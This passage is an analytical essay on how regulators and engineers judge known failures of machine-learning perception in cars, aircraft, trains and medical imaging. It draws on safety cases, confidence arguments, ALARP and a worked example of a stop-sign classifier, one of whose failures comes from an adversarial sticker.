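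Both texts cover vehicles that do all the driving within a stated design domain, including those that may ask a person to take over. The manufacturer must supply a safety case with claims, arguments and evidence, and run a safety management system that outsiders audit. An approval authority or a designated assessor reviews the safety case. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) points out that the texts don't prescribe a single performance figure. GlobalAutoRegs, a service that tracks vehicle rules, reports that a co-chair of the drafting group told the forum the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in use.

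Manufacturers must show that the vehicle drives at least as safely as a competent and careful human. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), they must also show that their simulators are credible and keep reporting on the vehicle's performance after release. An authority could therefore question results from a simulated road as empty as SMIRK's.

UN Regulation No. 185, the binding text, can't enter into force before the end of January 2027. A treaty notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives member countries six months to object, and the regulation enters into force at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of them do. Manufacturers can't obtain approval under it until then. UN News had expected the rules to enter into force about a month after the vote. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the drafting group has already asked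 for permission to prepare amendments to both texts.

The United States has no federal safety rule written for automated driving. Manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the road-safety regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and seek a recall afterwards. In January 2026, NHTSA requested public comments on a proposed UN template for national rules in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026). Countries in the treaty behind the template are expected to start their own rule-making once the UN forum responsible for it approves a text, but a country that decides it can't adopt the text only has to send the forum a written explanation.

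China has its own compulsory standard, GB 44721:2026. It will apply to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

### A death rate in a footnote

The EU's own approval rules for fully automated vehicles, set out in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), define an unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a human-driven vehicle doing a comparable job. The manufacturer proposes the acceptance criteria, and the approval authority checks the reasoning and may run any test it chooses. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) amended the rules in March 2026. The main change lets manufacturers sell automated parking systems in ordinary production numbers, according to ERTICO's *New EU rules for Automated Valet Parking*.

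A footnote in the 2022 text gives one of the few official figures for driverless vehicles. It suggests that one death per ten million hours of operation (10⁻⁷ per hour) could be a suitable criterion for bringing them to market. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

The American death rate that Kalra and Paddock used is about one death in 3.7 million hours at their assumed speed of 25 miles an hour. The EU figure is a little over a third of that rate. By the formula for error-free runs, showing with 95% confidence that a system meets the EU figure would take 30 million hours without a death, or 34 years for 100 vehicles driving day and night. A manufacturer will therefore have to support the figure with simulations, smaller tests and argument, and the authority will have to judge whether these are good enough.

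Some of the regulation's other requirements are much easier to test. For example, a vehicle travelling at up to 60 km/h must avoid hitting a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h. The regulation also lists missed detections, fog, shadows and sunlight as sources of danger. Manufacturers must account for glare, because the regulation's examples of critical situations include a low sun that dazzles the cameras.

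The regulation's cybersecurity clause is narrower. It requires protection from "unauthorised access" in accordance with UN Regulation 155, the UN's rule on vehicle cybersecurity, but someone who puts a patterned sticker on a stop sign doesn't access the vehicle. The comparison with human drivers is based on the overall level of risk. An attack at one junction hardly changes an average over millions of hours, even though a careful driver would still recognise the sign and stop.

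### Aircraft

Aviation regulators limit how often a failure may occur according to its consequences. A failure that would probably destroy the aircraft may occur no more than about once in a billion flight hours, while the limit for a minor failure, such as a wrong alert from the taxiing aid in Pai's example, is once in 1,000 hours. Butler and Finelli calculated that nobody can show that software meets the stricter limit by testing alone. The aviation software standard, DO-178C, therefore requires more thorough development as the consequences get worse, rather than a measured failure rate.

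Developers of neural networks can't complete all of those steps. Engineers have to trace each piece of software back to a written requirement, but nobody can do this for the millions of numbers in a trained network. They also have to show that their tests exercise the whole program. Thomas and Conrad (2025) explain in *Safety Argumentation for ML-Enabled Perception Systems for Autonomous Trains* that a network's program code is so simple that a single randomly chosen input can run most of it, which would make the testing appear nearly complete.

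EASA published its first detailed regulatory proposal on trustworthy AI, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 and took comments until February 2026. The proposal is not binding. It builds on a 2024 concept paper that divides AI systems into those that assist people, those that work in a team with people, and those that act largely on their own. The detailed guidance covers only the first two groups.

Under the concept paper, a developer would define the operational design domain, show that the data cover it, and estimate how well the network will perform on new inputs. The developer would also check whether small changes to the input cause large changes in the output. Separate objectives cover security risks that could affect safety, including threats specific to machine learning. The paper doesn't set a minimum accuracy under attack.

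The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been preparing a joint process standard for aviation products that contain AI, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324. They planned to publish it at the end of 2024, but Thomas and Conrad found it still unreleased in January 2025. Thomas and Conrad also describe an alternative to standards that list objectives, called *overarching properties*. The developer argues that the intended behaviour is the right one, that the product implements it correctly, and that any parts that weren't required do no unacceptable harm. This approach is closer to a safety case and leaves more to the regulator's judgement.

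### Trains

A driverless train on an ordinary railway has to detect people and obstacles on the track and brake for them, but not for harmless objects. Driverless metros offer little guidance because their tracks are usually closed off. Thomas and Conrad describe three ways to establish an acceptable risk under EU rail rules, each of which is hard to apply to machine learning.

A developer can make the safety case by following an accepted set of rules or by comparing the new system with one already in use. No accepted rules exist for safety-critical machine learning. The current European standard for railway software, EN 50716, mentions AI but doesn't explain how to certify it. For the comparison, the obvious candidate is a human driver. A simple assumption of one human error per 1,000 hours leads to quite demanding requirements for the machine. Yet Thomas and Conrad cite a study in which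 drivers could avoid only 30% of collisions even in good visibility, and they conclude that the comparison with human drivers needs rethinking.

The remaining method is to estimate the risk directly. One such analysis assigned automated driving functions *safety integrity levels* from SIL 1 to SIL 3, with SIL 3 only in exceptional cases. On the railway scale, SIL 1 allows one dangerous failure every 100,000 to 1 million hours, and SIL 3 allows one every 10 million to 100 million hours. The German research project safe.trAIn instead uses a target of a 1% probability of failure each time the system has to act.

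If dangerous obstacles appear once in 10,000 hours and the system misses 1% of them, it will have one dangerous miss per million hours, which is the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2. On a line where obstacles appear ten times as often, the same detector would have ten times as many dangerous misses. Testers can demonstrate the 1% target with 95% confidence by running the detector on 299 independent obstacles without a miss, provided that the obstacles are typical of the line.

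Under EU rules, an independent body assesses the risk analysis for a significant change, and a rail authority decides whether to authorise the train. Thomas and Conrad don't mention attackers in their list of safety goals. This omission matters less than it does for road signs, because the system has to find an object on the track however it got there. But the goals don't address an object that somebody has painted or covered so that the detector will miss it.

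### Medical images

In the United States, the FDA decides whether a company may sell software that reads medical images. For most such software, the company must show that the product is substantially equivalent to a device already on the market. The FDA has recommended safety cases for some products, notably infusion pumps, but it does not generally require them for imaging software.

The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices recommends that companies submit, among other things, the origin of the training and test data, performance in relevant groups of patients, the uncertainty of the results, and a plan for monitoring the device in use. A maker who followed it would have a good chance of discovering a problem like the surgical ink that made a skin-cancer classifier raise false alarms, but only if somebody had thought to test images with ink separately.

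The FDA and the company agree on goals for each imaging device, rather than applying one failure rate to all of them. In 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina without a doctor interpreting them. The goal was to detect 85% of patients with the disease, and in the trial the system detected 173 of 198, or 87.4%. This met the goal, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 82% to 91%, so the true rate could be somewhat below 85%. Roughly 200 patients with the disease would be far too few to show a failure rate as low as regulators expect in aviation.

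The draft guidance treats attacks on AI models as a cybersecurity matter and includes *model evasion*, in which someone crafts an input to make the model err, so adversarial inputs belong in the company's submission. Conventional security is also better suited to preventing altered scans than altered road signs, because an attacker usually has to get into the hospital's computers to change a scan. Authorised users are harder to stop because they don't need to break in. Samuel Finlayson and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that a doctor or clinic might alter images to obtain a payment from an insurer.

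A retrained classifier normally needs a new review if the changes could significantly affect its safety. In December 2024, the FDA issued final guidance on plans that describe future changes and the tests each new version must pass. If the FDA accepts such a plan, the company can make those changes without a new application.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act is unusual among laws in naming adversarial examples. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to reach and maintain an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. The provider must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. The article covers accidental failures and deliberate attacks in separate paragraphs.

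The paragraph on robustness requires a system to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and suggests backup systems and fail-safe plans as ways to achieve this. The next paragraph covers attempts by outsiders to change a system's use, outputs or performance by exploiting its weaknesses. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks, including manipulated training data and inputs designed to cause a mistake. This applies even if the attacker has no access to the system, as when someone puts a sticker in front of a camera to change the system's output.

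Article 15 sets no numerical threshold, and words such as "appropriate" are open to interpretation. The EU expects technical standards to fill in the details, and delays in writing them were a main reason it postponed these duties. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

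Article 15 is the law that most clearly covers a doctored stop sign, but it won't apply directly to cars, aircraft or trains, even after the later date. The Act leaves these products to their own laws, and the Commission only has to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes new rules under those laws. EASA's proposal is partly a response to this. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, Article 15 applies directly to AI in medical devices that need an outside assessment, but in December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices into the same group as cars.

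### Who is responsible for a sticker on a stop sign?

Suppose a manufacturer has a safety team that follows ISO 21448 and a security team that follows ISO/SAE 21434. The safety team learns that a printed pattern can hide a stop sign from the car. It leaves the problem to the security team because its own standard excludes deliberate attacks. The security team starts its analysis from the car's computers, software and connections. Nobody has broken into any of these, and the sign belongs to the city and is not part of the car. Both teams can finish their work without anyone testing the car against the pattern.

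*Adversarial Attacks against the Perception System of Autonomous Vehicles*, Gao's master's thesis supported by the Dutch vehicle authority, also argues that earlier regulations concentrated on the vehicle and its parts and neglected threats from the surroundings, including adversarial attacks.

The gap comes from how the work is divided, and a careful company can close it without waiting for a new standard. Pavlitska and colleagues say that ISO 21448 and ISO/SAE 21434 both cover robustness, and they used the cybersecurity standard's method to assess a sticker that makes a vehicle look like empty road. They rated the attack's feasibility as medium because the attacker has to get physically close. UN Regulation 155 also lists false satellite-navigation signals, which deceive a sensor from outside, among its examples of threats. A false sign deceives a camera in a similar way, but neither text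 requires a manufacturer to make that comparison.

Pavlitska and colleagues propose a joint assessment in which safety and security engineers start from the same description of the perception system and its weaknesses, and compare their goals at the end. This makes it less likely that both groups will overlook a known weakness, although someone still has to include it in the shared description.

The UN rules give an authority a better opportunity to ask about such attacks, because one safety case must support the claim that the whole vehicle is safe. According to Inside Global Tech, the rules also require cybersecurity measures, and authorities will check whether the manufacturer's scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. Researchers have been publishing sticker attacks on road signs since 2017, so a manufacturer would struggle to call them unforeseeable.

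UL 4600, EASA's concept paper, the FDA's draft and Article 15 go further by explicitly making attacks on machine learning part of what the developer must address, but they don't specify how much testing to do. One company could run a free attack program for an afternoon, while another could pay an independent team to attack its car on a test track for three months. Both could report that they had addressed adversarial examples, and the assessor would have to decide whether the first company's testing was enough.

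## How much confidence is enough to accept known failures?

Anyone who releases a classifier with known failures has to choose a tolerable failure rate and decide how confident they must be that the classifier meets it. Standards give much more guidance on the rate than on the confidence, as Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) point out in *Towards a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-based Systems*. Engineers also disagree about whether a low rate justifies accepting a failure that nobody can explain, or that somebody could cause on purpose.

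### A tiny failure rate and a small doubt

Suppose tests suggest that a car misses one stop sign in a million. There is a 1% chance that the argument behind this figure is wrong, perhaps because the test pictures include too few rainy nights, and in that case the car misses one sign in 1,000. The overall probability of a miss is then

$$0.99\times10^{-6}+0.01\times10^{-3}\approx1.1\times10^{-5},$$

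which is 11 times the estimate. Nearly all of it comes from the doubt. Better test results that cut the estimate to one in ten million would lower the total by only 8%, while halving the doubt would lower it by 45%.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that a calculated probability of a global catastrophe holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If the chance of a flaw in the argument is far larger than the calculated probability, the estimate is suspect. Their test case is the set of risk estimates for the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator.

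An assessor often can't say how bad things would be if the argument failed. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *Confidence*, therefore work out the worst case. If the assessor has a doubt of $x$ that the failure probability is below $y$, the worst possibility is that the system always fails when the doubt is justified. The probability of failure is then at most

$$(1-x)\,y+x=x+y-xy.$$

To justify a failure probability of one in 1,000 on this basis, an assessor who believes the probability is one in 10,000 needs 99.91% confidence in that belief. For a requirement of one in 100,000, the assessor needs more than 99.999% confidence, and Bloomfield and colleagues doubt that anyone would believe an expert who claimed that much. They also asked 12 experts to judge a safety system. Three gave it a very high failure rate. The others were about 90% confident that its failure probability was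 below 0.01, but their average estimate was 0.01 because the small chance that the system was much worse raised the average.

A few successes make the worst case less extreme, because they rule out a system that always fails. Bishop and colleagues consider an assessor who is 99% confident that the failure probability is below 0.0005. Before any use, the lowest upper bound the assessor can put on the probability of failure is 0.0105. The bound falls to 0.0012 after five successes and 0.00057 after 50. It never falls below 0.0005 unless the assessor also holds some belief about lower rates. The successes must be typical of use and correctly judged.

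Engineers can also lower the reliability they require of the component in doubt. In the early 1990s, the software that was to shut down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in Britain was required to fail no more than once in 10,000 demands. Experts could not agree that the evidence supported this. The assessors went back to the safety case for the whole plant and found that one failure in 1,000 was acceptable, partly because a simpler hardware system could also shut the reactor down. The regulators accepted the weaker claim, and later tests supported it.

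Confidence in a whole safety case is harder to quantify. Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway examined 12 proposed methods in 2017 and showed that all of them could give implausible results. For example, multiplying the confidence in each part gives 90% for ten claims held at 99% each, but deleting one claim and its evidence raises the result to 91%. In *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby described this method as a way to compare arguments, but they added in 2025 that they no longer recommended it for general use.

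### What risk is acceptable?

British safety law requires risks to be *as low as reasonably practicable* (ALARP). A company must adopt a safety measure unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the harm it would prevent. Suppose fitting lens hoods to 100,000 cars would prevent half a death over the cars' lifetime, and the regulator values preventing a death at £2 million, so the benefit is £1 million. The manufacturer should fit the hoods if they cost £10 per car, which also comes to £1 million, but could probably decline if they cost £200 per car, which is 20 times the benefit.

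ALARP applies even when the failure rate is within the target, so a manufacturer can't ignore a known failure that is cheap to fix. But applying it requires an estimate of the harm, which may be the most uncertain figure in the safety case. Bloomfield and colleagues mention a proposed companion principle, that developers should be *as confident as reasonably practicable* (ACARP) in what they claim. Rueß and Burton (2022) suggest a similar principle for AI in *Safe AI*. Such a principle would justify spending money on tests that reduce doubt about the product without changing it.

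Another test requires the new system to be at least as safe as the present one. Railway engineers call this "globally at least equivalent", where "globally" means that the new system may be worse in some respects if it is at least as safe overall. Dong and colleagues suggest this test for machine learning, with human performance as one possible comparison. Whether a system passes depends on the comparison chosen. A self-driving car may be safer than the average driver, because the average includes drunk drivers, and still be more dangerous than a careful driver.

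A third test is whether the system reduces harm overall. In 2017 a German government ethics commission made this "positive balance of risks" a condition for licensing automated driving. The test's weakness is that it adds up harm to different people. If human drivers would kill 80 vehicle occupants and 20 pedestrians, and automated cars would kill 20 occupants and 40 pedestrians, total deaths would fall by 40%. But the risk would double for pedestrians, who neither bought the cars nor agreed to the exchange.

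A classifier can reduce risk overall while increasing it for some groups. In 2023 Xinyue Li and colleagues tested eight research pedestrian detectors and found that they missed children much more often than adults. SMIRK, the simulated braking system, met its overall limit on misses but probably exceeded it for a construction worker. A manufacturer who relies on a net gain should therefore also report the risk to each group that might lose. Even a large gain for everyone may not be enough to justify deployment. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) ask how the public would react to a ten-to-one improvement.

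### Fifty failing pictures, judged by frequency and severity

To illustrate the disagreements, suppose a manufacturer randomly samples 400,000 approaches to different stop signs from its cars' recordings and finds that the classifier missed 50 of the signs. People who haven't seen the classifier's answers check one picture of each missed sign and confirm that all 50 show stop signs. In 36 pictures the sun is low behind the sign, in ten the sign is partly covered by leaves or snow, and three show no visible cause. The last picture shows an otherwise clean sign with a small sticker advertising a band. When engineers put a copy of the sticker on a test sign, the car misses the sign on 18 of 20 approaches.

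The cars also have a map that shows 95% of stop signs, and they stop at those signs even if the classifier misses them. The manufacturer has therefore decided to accept a classifier that misses one sign in 5,000.

Someone who judges failures only by frequency and severity would accept all 50. The measured rate is one in 8,000, with a 95% upper limit of about one in 6,300. Dong and colleagues take a similar view of robustness. This view has the merit of treating failures alike whether or not they look absurd, since an absurd-looking failure adds no more to the death rate than an ordinary one.

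However, the average can hide a concentrated risk. If the sun is low on 1% of approaches, the classifier misses 0.9% of signs in low sun and only one sign in 28,000 otherwise. A commuter who drives into a low sun at half of all stop signs would have a miss rate of about one in 220, more than 20 times the limit. People who live beside a junction where drivers face the sunset would bear a similar risk, even if they don't own the car. Measuring the miss rate separately for such conditions deals with this problem only if engineers know which conditions to separate.

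### Failures as reasons to doubt the argument

A *defeater* is a specific reason to doubt a claim in a safety case, which the developer must answer or accept as residual doubt. In *Eliminative Induction*, Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein (2013) propose that confidence in a claim should grow only as developers eliminate its defeaters. A successful test should therefore add confidence only when somebody can say which doubt it removes.

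A safety argument can face three kinds of defeater, or reason for doubt. A *rebutting* defeater is a counterexample to the claim, such as a picture of a stop sign that the classifier misses. An *undermining* defeater casts doubt on the evidence, for instance because the team tested an old version of the software. An *undercutting* defeater leaves the evidence intact but casts doubt on the conclusion drawn from it. For example, a perfect score on 30,000 daylight pictures may be genuine and still show little about night driving.

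The 50 pictures rebut the claim that the car finds every stop sign, but not the claim that it misses at most one in 5,000. A manufacturer could avoid rebuttal by stating every claim as a rate, but the three unexplained failures would still undercut the argument that the rate will stay the same. Engineers can predict how often the sun will be low in another city, but they can't do this for an unknown cause. This seems the best reason to treat unexplained failures differently from explained ones that are equally rare.

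Goodenough and colleagues express confidence as a count. In their example of a medical keypad, four of six doubts had been answered, which they write as 4|6. They warn that this is neither a fraction nor a probability, and they care mainly about the doubts that remain. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) notes that others have described limits to the method. One obvious limit is that the count gives equal weight to a trivial doubt and a fatal one. A manufacturer that answered 49 of its 50 failures, but not the sticker, would still have an excellent-looking count of 49|50.

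*Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby's method for safety cases, requires *indefeasible* confidence, which means that the developers have looked for doubts so thoroughly that they are confident none remains that could change the decision. They investigate each doubt, called a defeater, in its own argument. If the defeater is true, they must change the safety case or the system, unless they judge the flaw insignificant and accept it as a residual doubt. If it is false, they record why, so that a later reviewer with the same doubt can find the answer.

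To accept a residual doubt, the developers must show that its risk (the likelihood that they misjudged it, combined with the worst consequence) is below a threshold. Bloomfield and Rushby call a doubt *significant* if its risk alone exceeds the threshold, and *minor* if it doesn't but the combined risk of many such doubts might. Minor doubts are *manageable* if their number and combined severity stay below the threshold, so ten may be acceptable where 100 would not be. Doubts are *negligible* if they are trivial even in large numbers.

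The three unexplained failures could pass this test because, with 95% confidence, such failures affect at most one sign in 52,000 under the conditions sampled, and the map prevents most of the harm. The failure caused by the sticker could not pass, because one printed copy can make nearly every car miss the same sign.

Goodenough and colleagues admit that people can always raise more doubts. They stop when further doubts would no longer be credible, so much depends on the judgement of the person deciding. The method guards against confirmation bias only if that person wants to find problems. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) offer some help by providing templates for autonomous systems that list likely defeaters, or sources of doubt, including untreated hazards, personal bias and too little test coverage.

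A deeper difficulty is that Bloomfield and Rushby expect developers to understand the system almost completely, and nobody understands a large neural network that well. In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach* (2025), they argue that engineers should assure the safe use of AI within a system rather than try to make the AI itself safe. Engineers would then have to show that the car stays safe when the network misses a sign, as it did in the three unexplained pictures, which is easier than finding out why the network missed it.

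### What an attack costs and gains

Security engineers would look at the sticker first and have little interest in the sun. On their view, the useful questions about an attack are what it costs, what access it needs and what the attacker gains. A rough model is that a rational attacker goes ahead if

$$pG>C+L,$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $G$ the gain, $C$ the cost and $L$ the expected loss from being caught. The sticker costs pennies, needs no access to the car and works about 90% of the time. At a junction missing from the map, where 100 of these cars pass each day, the classifier would ordinarily miss the sign about once in 80 days. With the sticker it would miss it about 90 times a day.

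An expert may need months and a copy of the software to compute an attack, but after that anyone can print it. A safety case that relies on attacks being difficult should therefore be based on how difficult they are to repeat.

The attacker's gain is the weakest part of the model. Vandals may want only amusement, and a manufacturer can't measure a hostile state's interest in causing crashes. A manufacturer would therefore be unwise to accept the sticker failure because nobody seems to profit from it. The case for accepting it is stronger if a successful attack achieves little, for example because the car still slows down at every junction.

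This view also gives no way to compare an attack with the other dangers that the same budget must cover. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright reject the argument that, because attackers act intentionally, probability can't apply to security. They see in it the same reluctance to admit uncertainty that software experts once showed about program failures. An assessor can believe there is a 5% chance of a sticker attack next year without any record of past attacks. But that figure is a judgement, and a news report could change it overnight. The assessor can use it to help decide what to fix first, but shouldn't put it into a safety case as if it were a measured rate.

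### Limited release and monitoring

Some of the necessary evidence can come only from use, so a manufacturer might start with a few cars and weaker evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby call this "bootstrapping". An aircraft maker at first needs confidence only in the first few aircraft for their first few months, not the whole fleet for its lifetime. If engineers are 95% confident that the software has no critical faults, and it then runs for $n$ hours without failure, it is likely to run for another $10n$ hours without failure. By this rule, five tenfold stages lead from 10,000 hours to a billion.

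The calculation starts from confidence that there are no critical faults, so it doesn't apply to a classifier with 50 known failures. The manufacturer could apply the calculation only to the whole car, and only if it had good reason to think that the car handles missed signs safely. Otherwise, the manufacturer can use a limited release to measure the failure rate, but it can't multiply its record by ten at each stage.

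Suppose the manufacturer releases 200 cars that each pass 50 stop signs a day. If misses are equally common at mapped and unmapped signs, one of the cars will run a stop sign about every 16 days. Keeping the cars off the road when the sun is low would reduce this to about once every eight weeks. With 500,000 cars and no restriction on driving in low sun, it would happen about 156 times a day. A small fleet limits the harm from a mistaken estimate if the manufacturer can discover the mistake and withdraw the cars quickly.

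The car can detect a miss at a mapped sign by comparing the classifier's answer with the map. It can't do this at an unmapped sign, where a miss is dangerous, so somebody would have to review a random sample of recordings to find those misses. The first site must also resemble the next. Six good months in a dry city are poor evidence about performance in snow, and a lack of early attacks is little evidence about later ones, because attackers have less reason to target 200 cars than 500,000. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) uses the term "contextual doubt" for uncertainty about outside factors that the developer can't control, and suggests monitoring the safety case during deployment as one way to manage it.

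There is also an ethical objection, which Bloomfield and Rushby discuss and credit to Phil Koopman, that early adopters use a system while the evidence for it is weakest. Pedestrians near the first cars have even less choice about the risk. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright suggest a provisional safety rating that rises after a period of use, but say that the risk analysis must include the extra risk during that period. A limited release is therefore easier to defend with a trained driver at the wheel, and it should not be an excuse to skip tests that the manufacturer could have run beforehand.

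### Where the verdicts differ

| Failing pictures | Frequency and severity | Defeaters | Cost and gain of an attack | Limited release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 in low sun | Accept | Accept if the case shows that the car copes in low sun | Accept | Keep the cars off the road in low sun |
| 10 with leaves or snow | Accept | Accept after tests on more such signs | Accept, since the cover also hides the sign from people | Accept and count further misses |
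| 3 with no visible cause | Accept | Investigate, or justify as residual doubt | Check whether anyone could reproduce them | Accept and look for more |
| 1 with a sticker | Accept | Fix before release | Fix before release | Accept only if a driver can step in |

The sharpest disagreement is over one picture in 50. Judging that risk by frequency is a mistake, because the random sample measured how often the sticker had appeared on signs so far, and anyone can put it on more signs. The manufacturer should fix this weakness before a full release and then have independent testers attack the new version, since other stickers may also fool the classifier.

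Whether to accept the three unexplained failures depends on the size of the release. A failure rate of at most one in 52,000 is reassuring enough to make it reasonable to release a few cars on roads like those sampled, but it is much less reassuring for a release across a continent. The risk from the low-sun failures is acceptable on average but not for the commuter, and under ALARP the manufacturer would have to fit a cheap lens hood in any case.

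### Who has to prove what?

The manufacturer should have to show that the car is safe enough, because the manufacturer chose to create the risk, profits from the sales, and has the software and the recordings. A critic with one failing picture can't run 400,000 test approaches. It seems fair to ask the critic only for a correctly labelled picture from within the design domain, or for a believable way to produce one. Without some such requirement, critics could delay any product forever. Once a critic has met it, the manufacturer has to explain why the failure doesn't matter.

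Delay can also lead to deaths. In 2017 Nidhi Kalra and David Groves of RAND compared releasing cars that were 10% safer than human drivers with waiting until they were much safer. Early release saved more lives in most of their scenarios. This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it assumes that the cars are 10% safer, which the manufacturer still has to show.

The confidence required should grow with the severity of the harm. Bloomfield, Littlewood and Wright's worst-case rule requires the doubt to be smaller than the tolerable probability of failure. If a photo-sorting program may fail one time in 20, confidence a little above 95% can be enough. If a car may run one stop sign in 100,000 and relies only on the classifier to stop, the developer needs more than 99.999%. A backup that stops the car at 95% of signs, even when the classifier fails completely, lowers this to about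 99.98%. That is still more than engineers could credibly claim from judgement alone, so for severe harm they need a better backup or extensive evidence from use.
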